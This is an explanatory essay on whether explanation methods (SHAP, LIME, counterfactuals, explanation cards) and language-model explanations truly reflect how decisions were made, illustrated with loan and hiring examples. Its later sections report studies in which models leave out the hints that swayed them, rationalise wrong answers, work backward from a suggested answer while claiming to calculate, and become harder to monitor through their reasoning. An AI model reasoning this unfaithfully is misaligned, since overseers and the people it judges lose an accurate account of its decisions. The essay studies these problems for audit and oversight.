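Experiments can supply some of the missing outcomes. A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and see how many repay. An employer could interview some low-ranked candidates without telling the interviewers the software's rankings. Both could also run tests that need no agreed outcome, such as changing only the name on an application to see whether the score changes.

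These tests cannot show which outcome an organisation ought to pursue. Suppose an employer's software accurately predicts who will stay for five years. A rejected candidate may argue that length of service is a poor measure of merit and disadvantages people with caring responsibilities. The employer then has to explain why it chose that measure, and the accuracy of the predictions is no answer. Boris Babic and colleagues consider the enthusiasm for explainability in health care overstated, but they too allow that people may sometimes prefer a less accurate, interpretable system as "the price we pay for procedural fairness", the journalist Dave Pearson reports.

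## Do explanation methods report what a scoring model did?

A loan officer can read the reason for a refusal directly from a model that consists of two thresholds, 50 for income and 10 for savings. If the model is a neural network or a few hundred decision trees, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation from separate software. *Feature attribution* software gives each input a number for its share in the output, and other software searches for a counterfactual. The two-threshold model is a good test for both kinds of software because anyone can compare their explanations with the thresholds.

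### How SHAP divides up a refusal

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to machine learning in 2017. The inputs take the place of the participants. If there are *d* inputs, the share of input *j* is

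$$\Phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\})-v(J)\bigr)$$

Here *J* is any group of the other inputs. To find *v*(*J*), the software keeps the applicant's own values for the inputs in *J*, fills in the rest from a reference group of other people, and averages the model's outputs. The term in brackets is the change in that average when input *j* is added to the group. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs could be added.

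Take the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 4, and count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Suppose the reference group is a single approved applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 20. The software needs four outputs:

| Income | Savings | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (reference) | 20 (reference) | 1 |
| 40 (applicant) | 20 (reference) | 0 |
| 60 (reference) | 4 (applicant) | 0 |
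| 40 (applicant) | 4 (applicant) | 0 |

With two inputs, each change has a weight of one half. Income gets ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −½, and savings get the same. The two shares add up to −1, the difference between a refusal and an approval. The model still refuses an applicant who raises only their income to 50 or only their savings to 10, though an applicant who sees these shares might expect either change alone to help.

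The result also depends on the reference group. If the software compares the same applicant with a refused one who has an income of 60 and savings of 4, all four outputs are 0, so income and savings both get zero. If it uses all the bank's applicants, 62% of whom the model approves, each input gets −0.31. All these numbers correctly describe the same refusal.

SHAP does better when only one input is responsible for the result. Suppose an applicant with an income of 60 has savings of 12, but the database sends the model a savings figure of 0. With the approved applicant as the baseline, SHAP assigns 0 to income and −1 to savings, so it attributes the whole difference to the incorrect figure.

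Exact calculation soon becomes slow because each added input doubles the number of groups of inputs, and twenty inputs form about a million groups. Software therefore often estimates the values from a sample of groups.

LIME, the other well-known method, generates many random variations of the applicant and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, in which the variations closest to the applicant count most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Because the variations are random, two runs can explain the same refusal differently. If LIME varies the applicant's income by a typical amount of 10 and savings by 3, only about one variation in 280 would reach both thresholds. A run of 1,000 variations would contain three or four approvals on average and occasionally none, in which case both inputs would get a weight of zero. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*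 (2026), a study of credit scoring, describes an attribution as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it" and mentions this instability.

### The nearest approved applicant

A counterfactual, strictly defined, is the nearest input with the other outcome. For the applicant at (40, 4), it is (50, 10). The distance between them is 3 if a difference of 10 in income counts as much as a difference of 3 in savings. Unlike the SHAP values, the counterfactual shows that the applicant has to raise both income and savings.

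The applicant can also infer that no smaller change would have been enough. For example, an income of 48 and savings of 9 are at a distance of about 2.5, so the model must refuse them. This inference is valid only if the software has found the nearest point with the opposite outcome. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls that point a *strong* counterfactual and any other point with the opposite outcome a *weak* one. "We would have approved you with an income of 80 and savings of 30" is true but weak, and an applicant who followed it would save for years longer than necessary. In practice, software searches for a close point but does not guarantee that it is the closest.

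### Explanations that survive a scrambled model

In the best-known early test of explanation methods, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model. They replaced what trained networks had learned with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output, and redrew the heat maps after each step. A scrambled network recognises nothing, so a map that depends on the network should change.

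The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change at all. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers scrambled several layers, its maps still showed the outline of a bird but no longer agreed with its earlier maps on which pixels counted for the output and which counted against it.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could memorise those labels but only guess the labels of new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero for this network. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. People recognise the bird in the outline and assume that the network did too. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that for some methods,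 a numerical comparison could distinguish the trained and scrambled models when their maps looked very similar.

Researchers have since used the test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the maps from its own image model change a lot after scrambling. But passing the test is limited evidence. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the result depends on the images used, so the test alone is not enough to compare methods.

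Explanations of tabular data can have the same problem. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a model that classified breast tumours with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on random labels. The SHAP values of the two models were hard to tell apart. This evidence is more limited because it consists of charts for individual cases and does not measure how often the values look alike.

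### Biased models with innocent explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can hide a model's discrimination from regulators who use SHAP or LIME to look for it. They started with models that decided only on race, using US data on defendants and on crime in local communities, and with one that decided only on gender, using data on German loan applicants. They then disguised the models so that the explanations would look harmless.

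| Data | LIME blamed a harmless input | SHAP no longer put race or gender first |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% of cases | 84% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% |

The models built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the openly biased ones. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 in the biased model and 0 in the model built to fool it, while the weight of an invented input unrelated to race rose from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool. The models built for it agreed with the biased originals in only 75% to 91% of cases, and they hid the bias less often when the researchers designed them to make two harmless inputs look important instead of one.

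Both methods rely on a model's outputs for artificial people, and a model may treat those people fairly while discriminating against real ones. An auditor with access to the real decisions could more simply compare defendants' outcomes by race, without using an explanation method. That comparison would have exposed the disguised model that LIME missed.

These experiments involved deliberate fraud, so they do not show that an honest vendor's SHAP values are wrong. Researchers showed in 2021 that a developer can manipulate counterfactual explanations as well as attributions, by training a model whose counterfactuals are unstable.

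### Methods that disagree

Honest developers face a different problem because the methods often contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One had seen two explanations disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

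To measure the disagreement, the researchers then applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models for four datasets. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. On data about defendants, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs, and more still on news articles, where each word is an input. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches of a picture, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels showed almost no agreement.

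In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide.

The methods measure different things, so their explanations can disagree without any of them being false. For the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 4, the gradient is zero for both inputs, because a very small rise in either would not change the refusal. The SHAP value of each input is −½ if the applicant is compared with an approved one. Both results are correct, but an applicant who reads "your income contributed to this decision" in a letter cannot tell which result the statement is based on.

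### What can someone conclude from an attribution?

Researchers have since tried to establish what attributions can show. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties often cited in SHAP's favour. First, the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Second, if a model adds up a separate curve for each input, an input's share depends only on its own curve. Integrated Gradients also has both properties.

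A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise their score. If they ignored the explanation and randomly guessed "yes" 70% of the time, they would be right in 70% of the cases where more income helps and 30% of the cases where it does not, for a total of 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for moderately complex models, including ordinary neural networks, SHAP values alone cannot guarantee a higher total. Many models share the same SHAP values for a person, but their scores change in opposite directions when that person's data change.

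The loan model is too simple for the theorem to apply, but it shows how this kind of mistake happens. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 needs only 10 more in income to be approved. If the software compares this applicant with a refused one who has an income of 30 and savings of 20, income still gets a share of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives more examples where the only input that matters to a prediction has a SHAP value of 0, including some where the model's output changes smoothly.

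Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. The bank could run the applicant's data with incomes of 41, 42 and so on, and would see that no income is enough while savings stay at 4. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests assigning numbers to groups of inputs instead. It proves that this can work, while separate numbers for each input can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated. In the loan example, a single −1 for income and savings together would be a better summary than −0.5 for each.

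Günther and colleagues asked when an explanation provides any information beyond the decision. Of all the models the bank might be using, the refusal rules out those that would have approved the applicant, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation *informative* if it further restricts how the remaining models could treat some sample of other people. Without such a restriction, the applicant cannot safely conclude anything about how the model would treat them if their income were higher.

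SHAP values are provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, meaning trees that can apply any number of yes-or-no tests in a row. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income to the cent. A deep enough tree can put everyone else in tiny compartments of their own and give them any outcome without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Collecting explanations for more people does not help, no matter how many.

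The results are better for simpler models. If the applicant knows that the tree has at most a certain number of splits, SHAP values become informative. The bank's two thresholds are a tree with two splits. The same is true of weak counterfactuals, but strong ones are informative even for very complex models, because they show that everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the same decision.

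The theorem is about what someone can conclude with certainty from SHAP values, and does not show that they are usually misleading. It also assumes that two people almost never have exactly the same value, whereas real loan applications contain many round numbers and yes-or-no answers. Günther and colleagues themselves consider such explanations useful for exploring data or finding errors in code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

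Some measurements are less bleak. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored the faithfulness of SHAP and LIME on sets of models that predict about equally well. The score is a rank correlation, so random attributions get about 0 and perfect ones would get 1. For models of California house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. For models that predicted wine quality from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP scored only 0.29 and LIME 0.31. Attributions therefore carry information on average, which is enough for a developer looking for suspicious inputs across thousands of cases, but a score of 0.3 is a poor basis for telling one person why the bank refused them.

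### The bank chooses the explanation

When a developer explains a model to its own engineers, everyone wants the explanation to be accurate, but a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue has other interests. Bordt and colleagues argue that in situations like the bank's, the party giving the explanation can choose one that suits it without lying or tampering with the model.

The bank can choose the explanation method. Bordt and colleagues explained one person's predicted income with four methods and got four clearly different charts. The bank can also choose among the results of a single method. On the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A bank that wanted to avoid discussing age or nationality could pick one that mentions neither.

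The explanation also depends on the choice of model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one kind of model also worked for another that had made the same decision about the same person. On medical data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even where the predictions were the same. Finally, the bank can choose the reference group. In an artificial example with two groups of people, nearly all of the attribution moved from one input to the other when the reference group included both groups instead of only one. The bank in the loan example could compare the applicant only with refused customers and truthfully report that neither income nor savings had any effect.

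Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations. An examiner must be able to run the model to check whether the explanations match it, and can then test the model directly, for example for unequal treatment of men and women. The expert in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case made a similar request, for a year's scores calculated under the same rule. If society does not want to leave companies any of this discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to interpretable or otherwise restricted models.

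A law could remove some of the bank's discretion by prescribing the method and the reference group, though the bank would still choose its model. The US commentary on lending is a partial precedent, since one of the methods it accepts compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The argument is also weaker for counterfactuals than for attributions, because each of the 100 counterfactuals is a true statement that an applicant can use. Applicants lose out mainly if the bank picks one that is needlessly difficult to achieve, or one that stops working as soon as something else about them changes.

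### Explanation cards

Two of the researchers behind that argument, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, have since helped develop a partial remedy. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies state how far each explanation holds.

In their example, a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank is refused a loan. The lender tells her that she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to earn $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she would reach that balance at 34. But the lender has only told her that its model would approve a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of exactly $14,000. A complicated model could still reject her because she is two years older or has saved a little too much.

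An explanation card tells her whether this can happen. The researchers made one for a decision tree that they had trained on the South German Credit dataset, which covers past loans in Deutschmarks and labels each borrower a good or bad credit risk. The applicant has no savings, and the card advises opening a savings account and putting more than 100 marks in it. It then adds that:

- the advice remains valid as long as the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account;
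- housing and other loans make no difference;
- a change in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, could lead to another refusal;
- the model refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years of age for the same reason and would give them the same advice.

The card also reveals something odd about the model, since few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could cost them the loan.

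To produce such a card, the lender checks whether the counterfactual is *stable*, meaning that the model approves everyone within some range around it. The lender also checks whether going further in the same direction, such as saving even more, is always safe. The nearest counterfactual can be unstable. In the loan example, (50, 10) lies exactly on both thresholds, so an applicant who gets there and then spends a little of their savings will be refused again. A more useful card would recommend an income of 52 and savings of 11, and add that an income of at least 50 with savings of at least 10 is enough.

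SHAP needs a more technical card. In an example for doctors, a model predicts heart disease in a 43-year-old patient, and age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The values for older patients are higher, so a doctor might think that the predicted risk rises with age. In one model the researchers examined, it fell with age, because the shares of other inputs also changed. Their card therefore shows how the prediction itself changes when the software varies only the age of the patient and of the 50 most similar people. If the results differ too much, the doctor can see that the SHAP values are no guide to the effect of age. This problem does not arise in additive models, where each input has its own curve.

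Nobody has yet tested the cards on users. They also depend on the company's honesty, because the company still chooses which counterfactual goes on the card. But a card makes it harder to give advice that is true but useless, since the company would have to write that the advice fails if the applicant gets a year older.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Companies that want to comply with the AI Act need to know which method to use. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten common methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. These are some of the scores:

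| Method | Names only inputs that matter | Leaves out no input that matters | Covers the full rationale | Similar cases get similar explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, exact values | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Decision tree that imitates the model | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

They then decided which properties each article of the Act requires and calculated a weighted average. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, exact SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. Its average of 0.8 is the highest of the ten methods. DiCE gets about 0.67 by the same formula, mainly because it can return different counterfactuals each time it runs.

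SHAP can get top marks for faithfulness despite the theorem that its values can be uninformative, partly because the scores are relative. Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores have meaning only in comparison with the other methods. A 5 means that SHAP is more faithful than LIME, for instance, but the best of ten methods may still not be faithful enough.

The two papers also use different standards for explanations. Exact SHAP values are correct by the formula's definition, and they always add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation lets its recipient conclude anything about how the model would treat other data. They point out that repeating the decision ("the model refused you because it refused you") would be perfectly faithful but useless.

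This resolves only part of the conflict. The explanation that gives zero to both the refused applicant's income and savings clearly leaves out inputs that matter, so a score of 5 for including such inputs is too high, even for exact values.

Another reason for caution is how Sovrano and colleagues produced the scores. They asked ChatGPT 4o for first estimates based on their guidelines, then reviewed these against the literature and changed every one. They did not measure the methods on any model. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the weights of the legal requirements somewhat, but they did not vary the scores themselves. They also say that a high score does not prove compliance.

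Their ranking for Article 86 also fits poorly with the CJEU's GDPR ruling, which suggested that companies tell people which changes in their data would have altered the result. A counterfactual states such changes directly, but the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 4 could not work them out from a SHAP value of −0.31 for each.

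## Can developers explain how a language model reached its output?

Suppose the bank also buys a hiring tool that its vendor built on another company's large language model. The tool reads each CV, scores the candidate from 0 to 100 and adds a short explanation. The bank interviews everyone who scores at least 65. One candidate gets 58, with the explanation "limited leadership experience". Her CV shows that she led a team of six for three years and then spent two years out of work, and she suspects that the gap is the reason she didn't get an interview.

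The methods that explain credit models are of little use to her because those models take a short list of inputs, such as income and savings, while a CV can contain hundreds of words. If every word of a 600-word CV counted as an input, calculating exact SHAP values would require testing about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ groups of words. Even a good estimate would be hard to interpret, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. For example, "led a team" and "was led by a team" share most of their words but differ in meaning.

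But a language model, unlike a credit model, can also write its own explanation. MYCIN displayed the rules it ran on. A language model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, one word or part of a word at a time, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation behind the score. To find the real reason, a developer can study the reasoning the model writes before its answer, the numbers inside the model, or an explanation it writes afterwards.

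### Does the written reasoning mention what mattered?

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers often use a *hint test* to check whether it is faithful. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the clue almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then count how often the reasoning mentions the clue.

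In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then tended to choose that position in new questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, yet the models never mentioned the position in their reasoning. Instead, they wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers.

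Researchers at Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2025 with six kinds of hint and two newer models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models whose developers let anyone download them, using 498 questions and similar hints. In 10,276 cases a written hint changed the answer, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. The models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint mattered too:

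| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

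The hints that models acknowledged least often are similar to notes a recruiter might add to a candidate's file, such as "we rejected her last year" or "the head of sales doesn't rate her". A note like that could lower the candidate's score without appearing in the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, but these figures are not good evidence of progress since 2025. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader standard, and that the model itself may have changed. Judging the same 10,276 texts in a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

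In a rougher count based on keywords, Young also found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers shown to users did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the hiring tool displays only its final explanation, the bank may never see the one sentence that mentions the recruiter's note.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, since any short text has to leave out most of a model's calculation. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. With more computation, the share of texts that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. The objection is good if the omitted detail is minor, but it helps the candidate less,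 because she wants to know any reason that changed the result.

Another kind of test changes the model's written reasoning. If a step matters, deleting it should affect the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144. When researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12. In another of their examples, a model calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without mentioning the mistake. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

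*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to reflect how a model reached its answer if the model could not solve the task without it, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model can probably score a CV without writing anything first, so the hiring tool's written reasoning may have little to do with the score.

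### Can an explanation help someone predict the model?

The hint test also becomes harder to use as models improve, because fewer of them fall for hints, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a different test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases.

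They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company. Each model also explained its answer. Five other language models then had to predict its answer about a similar person, whose description differed in one or two details. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the score is

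$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of prediction errors that explanations eliminate. If explanations raise the share of correct predictions from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Using the chain of thought in place of the explanation led to the same conclusion.

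This is evidence that the explanations contain information, but much of it may not come from inside the model. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Scores for the other families differed by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the same figures imply that an outsider who saw only the question and the answer could have supplied most of the useful content.

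In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. One example involved a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An employer that relied on the stated principle would have missed that gender changed the outcome. When the models judged people's incomes, however, misleading explanations were no more common after a change of sex, race or age than after other changes.

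### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish some of their own measurements in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. In the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic stated that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Anthropic now publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning, which show that the problem persists in its models but is smaller in the more powerful ones. OpenAI also reports faithfulness tests, but Google DeepMind does not do so systematically.

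None of the three publishes a full set of tests. Davies and Bearman recommend using several because reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways. Hint tests can reveal a justification that the model constructed after settling on an answer. Deleting or changing steps can show that the text only gave the model room to calculate. Rewording the text can reveal information hidden in its exact wording, because the model's performance will drop if it depended on that information.

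The latest models may be harder to explain. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its system card reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". This means it is harder to tell what the model is doing by reading its reasoning. The card also suggests that the reasoning was less faithful in some situations, and reports that the model can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

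According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that repeatedly passes information through the same parts of the network so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard.

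A hiring vendor may not be able to see a language model's reasoning. Developers have reason to keep the full text private, since competitors could use it to train their own models. Davies and Bearman propose giving access to evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, groups that would not normally include a hiring vendor.

### Tracing an answer through the model

Researchers can also examine the model's calculations, as Amodei has urged companies to do, instead of relying on the model's own words. Anthropic's best-known attempt is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models.

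Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, built from 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at any time, and many correspond to one recognisable concept. To label a feature, the researchers read the texts that activate it. One might respond to mentions of Texas and another to words for capital cities.

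They then gave the model a short text and calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next word. This produced a graph of possible steps from the text to the answer. The graph contained too many features to read, so the researchers removed the ones with little influence and grouped the rest by hand. They also marked the parts that nobody can interpret, where the replacement failed to reproduce the original.

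The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how the original works. To test it, the researchers strengthened or suppressed a group of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

In one example, researchers gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, it output "Sacramento". The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

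Tracing can also show that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, while another computes the last digit. But when someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school, including carrying the 1.

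In another test, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It could not calculate the cosine, but the prompt mentioned that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning changed to match them. The graph let the researchers see directly that the model was working backward from the suggested answer, which they could only have inferred from a hint test.

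However, the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it revealed only a small part of the mechanism. It does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to use, so it could not show why the model relied on the hint about the cosine. According to Anthropic, understanding a graph took a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words. These figures date from March 2025, and newer tools may do better.

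Companies have still found uses for internal features, even if they cannot explain any single answer in full. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for features that were active when the model seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Researchers suppressed these features to see whether the model would still behave well, and it behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests.

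The hiring vendor could try doing its own tracing if it used a model that anyone can download. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes free software for this, which the company released in May 2025. The software requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a vendor that only rents access to a closed model cannot use it. Even with that access, tracing 400 candidates' CVs at three hours each would take 1,200 hours, and probably more, because a CV is much longer than the sentence about Dallas.

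### Reasons written after the decision

The easiest way for an employer to get an explanation is to ask the model to justify a decision. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) studied whether such justifications treat people equally. Veldanda gave five models the same 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, credit and criminal justice. Every scenario stated the decision, so the model only had to explain it. Veldanda then changed the person's name or another sign of gender, race, age or religion, and compared the two explanations.

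Across the 400 pairs, the explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. Veldanda reports that this and seven other differences are statistically significant, but their significance is weak evidence of bias. The study measured the size of each difference regardless of which person got the longer text. Two texts about different people almost never have the same length, so the average difference would be above zero even without bias. A fair comparison would need pairs of names from the same group, to show how much the explanations vary when the group stays the same.

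The average differences in a particular direction are more informative. Women received explanations about 17 words longer than men's, with more separate reasons. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer reasons than Christians, although only 40 pairs compared these groups. The study found no significant difference of this kind by race or age. Four of the 25 results in this part of the study were significant, while chance alone would produce about one.

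The average gap in length also differed between models, from 74 words for Qwen3 32B to 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Telling the model to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the gap in the two models Veldanda tested this way.

A more basic problem for employers is that a model can write a fluent rejection letter whatever the real reason for the rejection was. The models in the study had not made any of the decisions, so their explanations could not describe how anyone had reached them. Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision about the same person, and every request produced a text, apart from four technical failures.

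An explanation from the model that produced the score is a better starting point, but the same problem can arise. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection. It adds that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same request, so a single run proves little. If the bank asks again a week later why the candidate scored 58, the model may explain that score even though it would now give a different one.

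### Is the problem getting easier?

Mayne and colleagues argue that models' explanations of themselves, though imperfect, contain information developers should use, and that developers can now measure whether these explanations improve. There is some evidence that training helps. In another hint test, DeepSeek-R1, which its developer had trained to reason, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. Lindsey and colleagues expect tracing to become faster and more reliable, especially with help from AI.

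Barez and colleagues doubt that better training can make a language model's written reasoning fully match how it reached its answer, whatever the model's size. A model performs many calculations at once and can reach the same answer by several routes, whereas written reasoning presents one step after another. The researchers would like developers to build models that are easier to interpret from the start, but current models of this kind have to be much larger to perform as well as ordinary ones.

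They also worry that people already rely too much on written reasoning. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and found 217 whose methods or safety claims depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's calculation. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did this.

The hopeful results are averages over many explanations, but the candidate has only one. In Mayne and colleagues' study, roughly one in fifteen explanations from even the leading models misled all five predictors. Tracing could eventually settle individual cases, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss calculations that matter for safety.

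### What the employer could explain today

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hiring system of this kind. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores the candidates and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Some of these steps are much easier to explain than others:

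| Question | Where the answer comes from | Can the employer answer it today? |
|---|---|---|
| What part did the tool play? | The employer's records | Yes |
| What information about the candidate did it use? | Logs of the text that reached the model | Yes, if someone keeps them |
| Which changes would have led to an interview? | Repeated runs with an altered CV | Yes, for the changes that someone tests |
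| Why did this candidate score 58? | The model's explanation, checked with repeated runs | Partly |
| How did the model calculate the score? | Tracing | No |
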